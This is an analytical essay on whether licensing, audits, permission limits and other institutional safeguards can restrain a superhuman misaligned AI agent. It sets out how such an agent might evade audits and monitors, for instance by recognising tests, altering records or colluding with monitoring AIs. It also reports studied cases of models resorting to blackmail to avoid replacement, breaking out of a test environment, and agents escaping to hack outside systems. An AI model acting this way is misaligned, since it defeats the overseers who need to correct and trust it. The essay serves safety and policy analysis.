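# Can sociotechnical safety measures reduce the risk from superhuman AI agents?

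## What sociotechnical safety means and what it is asked to restrain

Sociotechnical safety is an approach to artificial intelligence (AI) that treats safety as a property of an AI system together with the people, organisations and rules around it. Its methods come largely from the study of accidents in aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries, and researchers have applied them mostly to AI products already in use, such as software that allocates medical care. There is disagreement about whether the same approach could lower the very different risk that an AI agent more capable than its overseers pursues aims they never gave it, and that they cannot stop it.

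Critics argue that laws and working practices suit current products but could not restrain a superhuman agent. Defenders point out that institutions determine whether anyone builds the agent, what it can access, and who notices when it goes wrong. Both sides tend to speak of "institutions" in general, which is part of the problem, because the term covers both a duty to publish a safety plan and a rule that keeps agents away from the power grid. There is little reason to expect these measures to succeed or fail together.

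### Safety as a property of the whole system

Sociotechnical safety draws on the engineering discipline of system safety. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, quotes its pioneer Nancy Leveson, who defines it as "the management of hazards: their identification, evaluation, elimination, and control". Leveson's list of what matters includes the attitudes of managers, the licensing of critical employees and the effect of the law on accident investigations.

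The discipline's central finding is that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification, and organisations are much of the reason. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Boeing's 737 MAX-8. Under business pressure, Boeing suppressed many safety activities around a new subsystem and argued to regulators that the subsystem's good record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. The airliner's version differed in important ways, pilots were not told about the differences, and fatal crashes followed. This happened even though the industry had a strong regulator and a certification process.

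Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, carries the idea over by defining a sociotechnical AI system as technical artefacts, human agents and institutions. If evaluators test only the artefacts, they leave what Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, call a sociotechnical gap: whether a false answer deceives anyone depends partly on who reads it and in what setting. (The similar phrase "sociotechnical alignment" usually means something else. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, reviewed 281 papers under that name, and their subject is how to make a model's behaviour socially desirable.)

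### The case that alignment methods are not enough

Technical alignment is work on making a model's aims and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. Developers do this mainly in training, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) uses the term "forward alignment" for such training and design methods, and "backward alignment" for the monitoring, testing and governance that limit harm when training has not fully worked. Sociotechnical safety overlaps with backward alignment.

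The best-known statement of the approach is *AI Safety on Whose Terms?*, published in *Science* in July 2023 by the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. At the time, large AI companies were reportedly investing in technical safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing systems. Lazar and Nelson judged the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and held that "only a sociotechnical approach" could truly limit the current and potential dangers of advanced AI.

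Lazar gave a reason that November, at a Stanford workshop for AI safety researchers and specialists in fairness and accountability. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) reports his argument that "safety" is a goal somebody has to set, and that setting it well takes both deep technical work and an understanding of incentives and power. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, supported the same view with a formal result from technical safety. Suppose a person cares about several independent features of the world, and a system optimises a proxy that measures only some of them. Hadfield-Menell and Simon Zhuang had shown that, under mild assumptions, long enough optimisation makes the outcome arbitrarily bad for that person, because the system reduces the unmeasured features to raise the measured ones. If each feature instead stands for the interests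 of a different person, anyone the designers leave out ends up worse off than before, rather than just missing the benefits. Some in the audience doubted the independence assumption, without which the conclusion may not follow.

In another Stanford talk, more relevant to superhuman agents, Shalaleh Rismani presented a hazard-analysis method called System Theoretic Process Analysis. The analyst names the losses to prevent, maps who or what controls each part of the system, identifies unsafe control actions, and writes out the scenarios in which they lead to a loss. According to the discussion, the method assumes that people have some control of the system and already know which losses they care about. Rismani thought a security framework would often suit intentional harm better. Kroll and colleagues would also generally presume that people act in good faith to avoid failure. An agent trying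 to get free of its operators breaks the assumptions of human control and good faith.

The computer scientist David Krueger gave the economic argument in a short talk, *Sociotechnical AI safety* (2023). Safety is expensive, and keeping a human in the loop is one of the most expensive parts. An organisation takes weeks to discuss its results and decide what to do next, while a developer that lets its AI continue on its own could cut that to perhaps milliseconds. Safety from human extinction is also a common good that benefits everyone, whoever pays for it, so each developer has reason to spend too little on it. Krueger imagined a system that would earn its maker a billion dollars but carry a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. With about eight billion people alive, the expected toll is about 8,000 deaths. The maker personally faces only a one-in-a-million risk of dying, which many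 people would accept for far less money.

Better alignment may even make this worse for a while. Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, but as alignment improves, the system becomes useful well before it becomes trustworthy. Krueger calls the pressure to deploy it in that interval the "ditch of danger". Even perfect alignment would not remove the risk. Krueger guessed that if everyone woke up a thousand times smarter, many people would start exploiting flaws in laws and norms that survive today because human cleverness is limited. If just the head of one AI company woke up that way, power would become extremely concentrated. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) conclude in *Misalignment or misuse?* that a system that faithfully serves its user also serves a user who wants a catastrophe. Großmann (2026) adds in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that well-aligned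 systems can still do harm through their interactions with one another and with the institutions around them.

Krueger's talk did not estimate the cost of safety, and much of it relies on thought experiments. The common-good argument is still hard to reject, because it follows from ordinary economics and needs no particular theory of how AI systems work. Like the claims of Lazar and Nelson, it shows that alignment methods alone leave dangers in place, and it gives society a reason to pressure developers. But it does not show that institutions could contain a misaligned agent once one exists. If anything, the thought experiment about sudden cleverness suggests they would struggle to, because such an agent would be well placed to find their flaws.

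Writers in the sociotechnical tradition also disagree about whether their work should cover such an agent. Kroll and colleagues expressly reject questions of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, because they think these questions distract from specific, real-world systems. That position partly explains why critics think the approach fits only present products. By contrast, *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, including Krueger, 2025) includes work on potential superintelligence in its scope.

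### What the safeguards act on

An institutional safeguard is a rule, body or practice outside the model that limits what AI developers, users or agents can do. The main kinds differ in whom or what they act on.

| Acts on | Safeguard | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Licence | A company may not release a model until a public authority agrees |
| | Outside audit | An independent firm checks the company's safety tests and reports on them |
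| | Published safety framework | A company states in advance which test results would stop a release |
| | Incident reporting | A company must tell the government when its model breaks into an outside system |
| | Liability | A court can make a developer pay for harm that its model causes |
| | Whistleblower protection | An engineer can report a skipped test and keep the job |
| Deployed agents | Permission limits | An agent can read a firm's accounts but cannot move money |
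| | Separation of duties | One agent prepares a payment, and a person or an unrelated system approves it |
| | Takeover and shutdown | Operators keep a tested way to halt an agent and undo its changes |
| Surrounding society | Downstream defence | DNA suppliers screen orders for dangerous sequences |
| | Accident investigation | An independent board studies a failure and publishes the causes |
| | Shared warnings | One country's agency alerts others to a new kind of attack |

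Downstream defence, in the table's last group, means putting protections where harm would occur instead of in the model. Secure infrastructure is another example. A licence influences the company's directors, not the agent, and the directors may respond by waiting or by testing more. Permission limits constrain the agent directly, so they have to withstand whatever it tries.

Many of these safeguards are uncommon. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30 per cent (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for limiting permissions and controlling deployment, or for reporting incidents and near misses.

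### The agent they would have to restrain

The World Internet Conference defines an AI agent as a system that plans and carries out a task of many steps, using tools and acting on its surroundings with little human intervention. By late 2026 such systems are strong. The Conference found that they continued to improve at software engineering and that some match or exceed human baselines on particular kinds of task. *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), reports striking advances over the past year in areas from mathematics to coding. It also reports that models have found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

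A misaligned agent is an AI system that acts over many steps towards aims its developers or users did not intend. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two main ways training could produce one. In goal misspecification, the instructions or rewards are ambiguous, and the agent acts on an interpretation nobody wanted. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent learns a goal that produces good behaviour throughout training and testing but unintended behaviour in real use. In both cases, Bengio and colleagues expect trouble from subgoals such as staying switched on and gaining resources, because these help with almost any aim. They regard the probability of a resulting catastrophe as unknown and argue for caution because of how severe it would be.

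Harm alone does not show that an agent was misaligned. As Großmann argues, an aligned system can cause an accident and a misaligned one may do no damage, so misalignment has to be judged against an intention that somebody fixed beforehand. The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026 meets that standard. METR, which evaluates AI agents, classed it as a misalignment incident because agents recognised that an attack on outside systems was unintended and kept taking part.

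A superhuman agent outperforms the best humans, or the organisation overseeing it, at most tasks that matter for getting its way, such as deception, persuasion, programming and long-range planning. Excelling at one task does not make an agent superhuman in this sense. A pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic but poses no threat, and an agent could be far better than mathematicians at mathematics but still clumsy at these other tasks.

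The overseer of a frontier model would be an organisation, such as a safety team or an auditing firm, rather than one person. It would have access controls, records of past behaviour and its own AI models to review an agent's actions faster than any employee could. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) describes a similar arrangement, an "existential safety system", as an organisational unit made up of humans, automated tools or both. An agent that could outwit any single auditor might well fail to outwit forty auditors with good monitoring software.

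The comparison must also include the agent's advantages. Bengio and colleagues point out that AI systems can exchange information at high bandwidth and run many instances of themselves in parallel, so a thousand copies of an agent that is only expert-level may be too much for those forty auditors. Organisations are also slow, and a public regulator may have weaker AI tools than the company it supervises. The important gap is between the two sides with all their resources included, and it can shrink or grow without any change in the agent.

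Some writers expect people with AI tools to keep pace with AI systems, so they doubt that any system could pass this test. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against this view and against the further claim that control would be enough without alignment.

### A licensing law as the running example

Suppose a country passes a law requiring developers to get a licence before releasing a model above a certain level of ability. The developer must hire an outside auditor from an official list, who tests the model, inspects the developer's safety records and reports to a licensing authority. The authority can grant the licence, attach conditions or refuse. A developer that releases such a model without a licence faces heavy fines.

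The imagined law includes an authority that can say no, which goes beyond both existing American laws and a bill now before Congress. The laws in California, New York and Illinois focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Singer and colleagues describe California's approach as "trust but verify," in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies gain powers to check. The bill, the FRONTIER Act, would go further than the state laws by making the largest developers submit their models to independent audits, and OpenAI supports parts of it, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* in September 2026.

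Whether this law would lower the risk from a superhuman misaligned agent depends on several questions. The least cooperative agent imaginable is a sensible place to start, because that case determines how much the rest of the law must do.

1. Would the law hold against an agent that works to defeat it? The adversarial-agent objection is the argument that a capable misaligned agent would look for and exploit the weak points of any institution meant to restrain it, the auditor included.
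2. Which threat models does the law affect? A threat model is a specific account of how harm would come about, step by step, and a release licence acts at one particular step.
3. Is there time for it to work? An audit may take months. Takeoff speed, meaning how fast AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond human ability, determines how much changes in those months.
4. Have human institutions ever managed to oversee people more capable than the overseers, and does their success carry over to machines?
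5. Can a penalty influence the agent itself? A fine gives a company a motive to comply. An AI agent may own nothing and fear nothing, or it may have aims that rules could serve or frustrate.
6. Does the law apply at the right decision? Before release come the decision to train a model and the decision to begin internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release.
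7. Can the auditor find out what the authority needs to know? That depends on technical assurance: methods such as tests, interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and monitoring, which produce evidence about what a model can do, tends to do or is doing.
8. What would the effort displace? A law that passes every other test could still be a poor choice if it drew people and money away from work on misalignment.

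## Would the safeguard hold against an agent that works to defeat it?

Under the imagined law, an outside auditor tests a model and a public authority decides whether the developer may release it. If the developer has been careless, the audit has a fair chance of showing it. The adversarial-agent objection is about a harder case, in which the model has aims of its own and passing the audit helps it reach them. The argument has four premises:

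1. The agent has aims that its overseers would reject.
2. It foresees that they would stop or change it if they found out.
3. It can model the institution around it, including who checks what and which results would alarm them.
4. It is capable enough to find a gap and get through before anyone can react.

When all four premises hold, the institution works only until the agent finds a gap, and its records may look excellent until then. The outcome is much better if even one premise fails. An agent that does not foresee being stopped misbehaves where people can see it, and an agent that cannot find a gap tries to defeat the institution and fails.

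### Where the argument comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this pattern the "treacherous turn" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. While an AI is weak, cooperating serves almost any aim it might have, because people release and trust systems that cooperate. Once it is too strong for anyone to stop, it no longer has that reason to cooperate. Both a safe system and a dangerous one that understood its position would therefore behave well in testing.

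In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, write that they expect a superintelligence built with anything like present techniques to kill everyone on Earth. Yudkowsky was warning about uncontrollable superintelligence long before the current wave of interest in AI, according to The Decoder.

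MIRI's *The Problem*, an essay first posted in early 2025, gives the reasoning behind each premise. In this argument, a system has an "aim" if it keeps steering towards an outcome whatever its opponent does, as the chess program Stockfish does towards a win, even if it has no feelings. MIRI expects training to produce the wrong aims, much as evolution selected for reproduction and produced creatures that like sugar and fat. Like Bengio and colleagues, MIRI thinks almost any aim gives a capable system a reason to avoid shutdown, and it adds that the system would have the same reason to stop people changing its aim. The obvious strategy is then to "lay low and act nice until you have an opportunity to seize power", which MIRI thinks even fairly unintelligent humans can manage. A superintelligence could also prepare many takeover attempts at once and would need only one to work.

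MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively. In May 2026, the institute still called catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods (MIRI, 2026).

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer almost no empirical evidence. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* collects a good deal of the evidence that does exist. In 2025, for example, Lynch and colleagues put models in an artificial setting where only harmful acts would let them avoid replacement or achieve their goals. In at least some cases, models from every developer tested resorted to such acts, including blackmailing officials and leaking secrets to competitors. In an earlier case, OpenAI gave its o1 model a hacking exercise, but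 the target server failed to start. The model scanned its surroundings, found a flaw in the test software and broke into the program hosting the whole exercise. This is weak evidence of bad aims, because the model was still pursuing the task its testers had set, but it is better evidence that a model can find a gap nobody had planned for.

More recent evidence comes from outside the laboratory. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* how agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, soon reached the internet and began hacking other companies in July. The agents coordinated with one another and sought resources, which fits the first three premises reasonably well. But the case does not fit the fourth, which requires an agent to get beyond the reach of any response, because people found out about these agents and investigated.

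### Why accident prevention can fail against an opponent

In the accidents that shaped the sociotechnical tradition, the hazard does not react to the precautions. Ice forms on an aircraft's wings just as often after the airline buys de-icing equipment. Accident rates therefore stay roughly stable until somebody changes the equipment, the procedures or the conditions of use, so engineers can measure the rate and add safeguards until it is low enough. For example, if two inspectors each miss one faulty bolt in 100, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both miss about one in 10,000.

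This calculation fails when there is a saboteur. Suppose neither inspector can see one rare kind of crack. Ordinary wear seldom produces it, so it hardly affects the accident rate. But a saboteur who learns how the inspectors work will produce that crack every time, and they will miss nearly all of the sabotage even though they are as skilled as before. Adding a third inspector helps only if that inspector looks at something the other two do not.

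An agent can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 63 per cent. This supports MIRI's point that only one attempt needs to work, but that calculation applies only if the agent can continue after each failure. Suppose each attempt also carries a 20 per cent chance that overseers notice and shut the agent down for good. Being caught is then 20 times as likely as getting through, so the agent's chance of ever succeeding is 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent, however long it continues. If the overseers notice only one attempt in 1,000, that chance rises to about 91 per cent. It depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so better monitoring can reduce the risk as much as a stronger barrier.

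These calculations assume the agent makes its attempts blindly. A capable agent would wait for an opportunity where it was likely to succeed and unlikely to be noticed, which is Bostrom's treacherous turn again. The calculations also assume shutdown is final, which is false if copies of the agent are running elsewhere.

Institutions do cope with opponents. Banks, for example, design their procedures with thieves in mind, and Rismani similarly remarks that a security framework would often suit intentional harm better. But a safeguard that has worked well against accidents needs to be reassessed before anyone relies on it against an agent that works to defeat it.

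### Keeping capable systems weak

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most detailed case for relying on ordinary safeguards in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely but deny that this must end in a loss of control. They argue that a capable system becomes dangerous on a catastrophic scale only if it acquires a great deal of power, meaning the ability to change its environment. They would concentrate on keeping systems from becoming powerful, while people who worry about superintelligence tend to be pessimistic about preventing this and so concentrate on aligning systems that will be powerful anyway.

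Narayanan and Kapoor's methods are mostly familiar from other kinds of software. For example, under the security principle of least privilege, an agent that handles refunds for a shop gets access only to what refunds require, so it cannot read the payroll. A circuit breaker halts the agent when refunds pass a set total in an hour. Payments stay reversible for a few days, an auditor samples past decisions, and a monitoring program alerts an employee to anything unusual. Narayanan and Kapoor place these methods between two extremes, trusting the model's own alignment and making a person approve every action, and see only a limited role for either. Requiring approval for every action either leads the person to approve without checking or loses out to a cheaper and less safe arrangement.

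They also want the primary defences to be downstream, where harm would occur. In their phishing example, a model asked for a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, so the effective protections are mail filters, secure browsers and staff training. They apply the same reasoning to misalignment, since hardened infrastructure resists an attack whether a person or an AI launches it.

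That step from misuse to misalignment is reasonable but incomplete. A mail filter screens messages from outsiders, but a misaligned agent may be the firm's own assistant, with a valid password and a legitimate reason to be in the system. Against that agent, the useful parts of the programme are the internal controls, such as narrow permissions and separate approval for payments.

They also argue that an AI would have to perform reliably in less critical work long before anyone gave it important decisions. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it, so an AI that took commands too literally would never reach a position where it could do catastrophic damage.

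This is convincing for clumsy systems, but less so for an agent that knows why people are watching. Statisticians have a rule of thumb that after 3,000 trials without a failure, one can be about 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below one in 1,000. The rule holds only if the trials resemble later use. If an agent is waiting for an opportunity, trials that contain no opportunity worth taking don't meet that condition, even if there are 30,000 of them.

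Researchers call this possibility deceptive alignment, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider it "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". Developers can inspect a model's internal workings, which a bank cannot do with its staff, and progress in AI improves the detection of deception as well as the ability to deceive. Existing controls on important decisions, such as those in finance, would add further protection. Researchers can build on these points, but they don't establish whether an auditor can trust the inspection today, and an engineering problem may not be solved in time.

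Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their essay because it involves classified capabilities and needs separate treatment. This is a serious limit on applying their argument to powerful agents generally, because an armed force may give an AI system the kind of power they want to withhold.

### Hackers and intelligence services

Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, answered the essay in 2025. They borrow a distinction from the computer scientist James Mickens, who jokingly divides all security threats into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and not-Mossad. A good password and caution about strange emails will defeat most attackers, but they won't stop Mossad if it wants your data.

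Ordinary cybersecurity assumes that defenders know which parts of their own system they can trust (such as a spam filter), that attackers will spend less than a state would on any one target, and that courts and police will still be working after an attack. Spy agencies can't assume these things, so besides securing their computers, they work hard to find out whether their own staff are loyal. Alexander and colleagues think a superintelligent opponent would break all three assumptions, and they look to alignment to avoid having such an opponent in the first place.

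They still think control is important while AI is near human level, because it gives people time to find something better. In their published scenario, *AI 2027*, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive in the better ending. They also accept that the safeguards might work indefinitely if AI stayed as limited as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The two sides therefore agree about much of what to do now, but disagree about how long it will keep working, which depends on how fast AI improves itself.

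Alexander and colleagues also doubt that organisations will make AI systems earn trust gradually. They cite the social media platform X, which updated its chatbot Grok, apparently without testing the update, after which Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". The company took Grok down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people kept consulting it. They also mention a survey in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without a hospital having decided on its use. Both examples show people skipping the cautious steps on which Narayanan and Kapoor rely, and the doctors did so in work where mistakes can kill. However, neither example involves handing over real power, since a chatbot's posts don't move money and a doctor still signs the prescription.

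Narayanan and Kapoor expect defenders to use AI too, and often to gain more from it than attackers. In an appendix, Alexander and colleagues make their most damaging point, that there is no defence if the defenders' AI is also misaligned. Near the end of their worse scenario, the United States and China each rely on an AI to guard against the other's, and the two AIs make a deal with each other. Alexander and colleagues concede in a footnote that defence might still be possible if only some of the systems were misaligned, but they worry that alignment may be so hard that all of them would be. A safeguard that uses one AI to monitor another could therefore fail if both have the same faults, as two copies of one model very probably would.

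### Which premises are in doubt

The disagreement about bad aims is partly about how to treat uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, by which they mean that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that research might settle it. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which briefly seemed to have a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, until better measurements settled the question. By contrast, they think more research cannot remove the uncertainty about nuclear war. Alexander and colleagues reject this contrast because forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On one forecasting site, the middle half of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 runs from 16 to 40 per cent. And if research might show that a risk is real, uncertainty about it is a poor reason to act as though it were absent.

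Alexander and colleagues have the stronger argument here. An unresolved risk can justify a safeguard, particularly a cheap one, but it does not justify MIRI's figure of 90 per cent, which requires confidence in every step of the argument. Someone who gave each of the four premises an 80 per cent chance, and treated them as independent, would give the conclusion only a 41 per cent chance.

The conditions this objection depends on are not really independent, though, because general capability makes three of them likely together. A superhuman agent would almost certainly notice that people might switch it off, and work out what an auditor looks for. Once someone grants that such an agent exists and has bad aims, most of the objection follows. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this conclusion by denying that such an agent will exist. They see no useful sense in which AI could be more intelligent than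 people who use AI. They are therefore assuming that capability is limited, even though they accept unlimited progress, because people using AI would have to keep up with whatever the AI can do alone.

Sometimes the team will keep up with the agent, because it has more information about its own organisation and can use AI tools that it has good reason to trust. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of superintelligence as a machine intelligence that "exceeds every human at almost every mental task". This compares the machine with individual people, so an auditing firm might still beat it. But if the firm's people mostly accept their AI tools' output, as Narayanan and Kapoor admit a human partner does in chess, then the tools have to keep up with the agent, and somebody has to have checked those tools.

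An agent that could persuade people to help it would need fewer technical gaps to defeat a safeguard. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander and colleagues see no reason for the limit to be at the human level, since some people are already much more persuasive than others. Even if the prediction is right, an agent might still deceive its overseers about the facts. Fraud victims usually believe they are protecting their savings, and an agent could likewise give an engineer a false account of what a piece of code does without trying to change his loyalties.

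The objection does not account for how little power a new AI agent starts with. MIRI quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who compares humanity's position to playing chess against a program that always finds better moves. But chess players start with the same pieces, and a grandmaster who starts without a queen can lose to a decent club player. A new AI agent starts without money, legal rights or a body, and it runs on computers that people can turn off. Its skill has to make up for these disadvantages before anybody reacts.

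The first of MIRI's two answers is technological. MIRI pictures a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than humans, and so do roughly two centuries of thinking each week. It admits that experiments would slow them down. It says less about the enormous amount of computing equipment they would need, which someone would have to supply and leave running. The argument is therefore about what an agent would do once it already had a great deal of power.

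The other answer is more worrying because it requires no extraordinary invention. People build AI to have large effects on the world, so they will give it the access it needs. MIRI accepts that one could make a superintelligence harmless by burying it without a network connection, but then it would be useless. Every permission that makes an agent valuable also gives it something it could use against the safeguard, and its owner has a commercial reason to grant the next one. Narayanan and Kapoor think the dangers of giving up control will naturally limit how much access people grant. That seems right when an agent makes visible mistakes, but much less so once it has performed superbly for two years.

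This objection weakens the case for relying on human teams more than the case for limiting the agent's power. Some limits hold even if nobody can outguess the agent. An agent that has never received a password cannot misuse it unless it finds another way to get it. A mathematical proof that a program meets its specification remains valid however capable the attacker is, although it covers only what the specification mentions. But safeguards that rely on a person or program judging whether the agent's work looks honest get weaker as the agent improves. Any real system will use both kinds of safeguard, and a legislator should want to know how much depends on those judgments.

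### What this means for the audit and the licence

The imagined law acts on the company directly and on the agent only through the company. It has the usual strengths against a careless or dishonest company, since directors dislike fines and an engineer who knows about a skipped test may tell someone. The agent has several ways around it. It may recognise the tests and behave well during them. If the developer uses its own agents to run tests and write up the results, a misaligned agent can also alter the records that the auditor reads. It could also exploit the auditor's own AI tools, especially if they come from the same developer. And since the licence applies only to release, an agent already at work inside the company may not need to get past the audit.

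If the auditor catches a model deceiving its testers, the authority has a good reason to refuse the licence. A clean report is a much weaker reason to grant one, and it gets weaker as the model gets more capable. The law would therefore do most good when the authority refuses a licence or attaches conditions that hold whatever the agent's aims are, such as a ban on giving the agent any access to power stations.

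MIRI would go much further. MIRI (2025) judged that even if the whole world restricted frontier development to a single project under tight international controls, by far the most likely result would be that everyone dies. A licence that ends in approval would hardly reassure anyone who believes that. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) reports that only a global halt, among the governance scenarios MIRI compared, avoided an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would stop dangerous advances while leaving safe current uses available. MIRI also wants an "off switch" for frontier development, which would require governments to track the relevant hardware and confine advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites.

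Measures to prevent the creation of a superhuman agent, such as treaties, are institutional safeguards too, and the best-known critics of containment propose them. Their position is consistent because a treaty signed before such an agent exists has only human opponents, such as companies that would cheat for profit or governments that fear a rival. These opponents are difficult to deal with, but states have experience with them. The objection that an agent would work to defeat the safeguard is therefore a strong argument against relying on institutions to contain it, but a weak argument against using them to prevent its creation.

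Narayanan and Kapoor dislike licences for nearly the opposite reason. They count a licence to build or distribute powerful AI as a form of nonproliferation, along with export controls and bans on openly released models. They argue that malicious developers would ignore it, that falling training costs would make it harder to enforce, and that it would concentrate the market in a few companies whose models everyone else would depend on. They also doubt that a state can legitimately restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people reject. Yet they credit the threat of losing a licence with restraining self-driving car companies, and they think Cruise fell behind Waymo largely because it lost its licence. A self-driving licence, however, covers a single use in which failures are visible. The example is a good argument for licensing particular uses of AI, but such licences would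 help little against an agent that avoids visible failures until it no longer needs to.

A legislature could respond to this objection by strengthening the law. It could require auditors to collect their own records and to use AI tools from a developer other than the one under inspection. It could also let them vary the tests without notice and check whether the permission limits hold when a skilled team tries to break them. These changes would make the safeguard harder for an agent near human level to defeat, and that is where both sides of the exchange expect control to work. They would not make it safe to approve a superhuman agent whose aims nobody can check, so the law would have to make refusal the default for such an agent.

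## Which paths to catastrophe can institutions affect?

The adversarial-agent objection assumes a single agent that tries to get past its overseers. Several accounts of AI catastrophe involve no such agent, and in others the danger begins long before any audit. The same safeguard can be almost useless on one path and very effective on another. Whether institutions can help therefore depends on the threat model, and for each one we need to find the last step at which an institution could still change the outcome.

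### Two ways to sort the dangers

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two hypotheses about how AI could cause human extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover. In the decisive hypothesis, the cause is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically a superintelligent system taking control. In the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions build up and interact, making societies less and less able to absorb them, until a fairly modest shock sets off a collapse.

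Her illustration of the second kind is set in 2040 and does not require superintelligence. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and criminals hack smart mirrors and refrigerators to steal people's identities. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, years of disinformation hamper efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

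Kasirzadeh thinks decisive and accumulative risks need different institutions, and she would run both together. For decisive risk she wants centralised control modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI development and a coordinated emergency response. For accumulative risk she wants a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators track risk across a banking system.

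Google DeepMind sorts the dangers by who, if anyone, intends harm. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe four classes:

- Misuse: a user deliberately gets a system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes.
- Misalignment: the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend.
- Mistakes: the system causes harm without realising it, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line that needs repair.
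- Structural risks: harm comes from the way several people, organisations or AI systems interact, and fixing any one of them would not have prevented it.

The paper offers technical plans for misuse and misalignment only. Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, already makes severe harm from them unlikely. They leave out structural risks because these are much harder for a developer to address and "often require new norms or institutions". One of the leading AI companies thus accepts that technical work on its own models can't address some severe risks, though this doesn't show that existing institutions can deal with them.

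Shah and colleagues also warn that their classes overlap and leave gaps, and that many real scenarios would combine more than one class. The paths below also combine classes, to varying degrees.

### A sudden takeover by one system

Kasirzadeh breaks the decisive path into steps. First, a developer creates a misaligned superintelligence. Its actions then spread quickly from computers to markets, factories and power supplies because modern infrastructure is so interconnected. More computing power gives the system better strategies, which it uses to get more computing power, and each round leaves people less able to intervene. Nothing limits the system the way scarce prey limits a population of predators.

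Two of these steps depend on people's earlier decisions to train the system and to run it where it can reach the things it would take over. Kasirzadeh's scenario assumes access to manufacturing and energy grids, but a country could keep its grid controls off every network the system touches. That might well stop a moderately capable agent, but a superhuman one might talk an engineer into connecting it or find a route that nobody knew existed. A legislature that takes such an agent seriously should treat the decision to train it as the last step it can count on controlling.

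The safeguard at that step is a limit on training, such as the treaty and hardware tracking that MIRI wants, and only people could cheat on it. It is less clear whether anyone would recognise the dangerous training run in advance. Shah and colleagues assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will not jump if computing power and research effort increase gradually, though progress could still be very fast in calendar time. If they are right, the model before the dangerous one should already show some of the dangerous abilities, and an authority could stop there. They think that if a single step led from chatbots to a system that could replace all human work, developers would very likely have missed some major problem.

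In *What failure looks like*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) thought an AI catastrophe would probably not look like a malicious system surprising everyone, though he expected it to look more like that if AI improved fast enough.

### A misaligned model inside its developer

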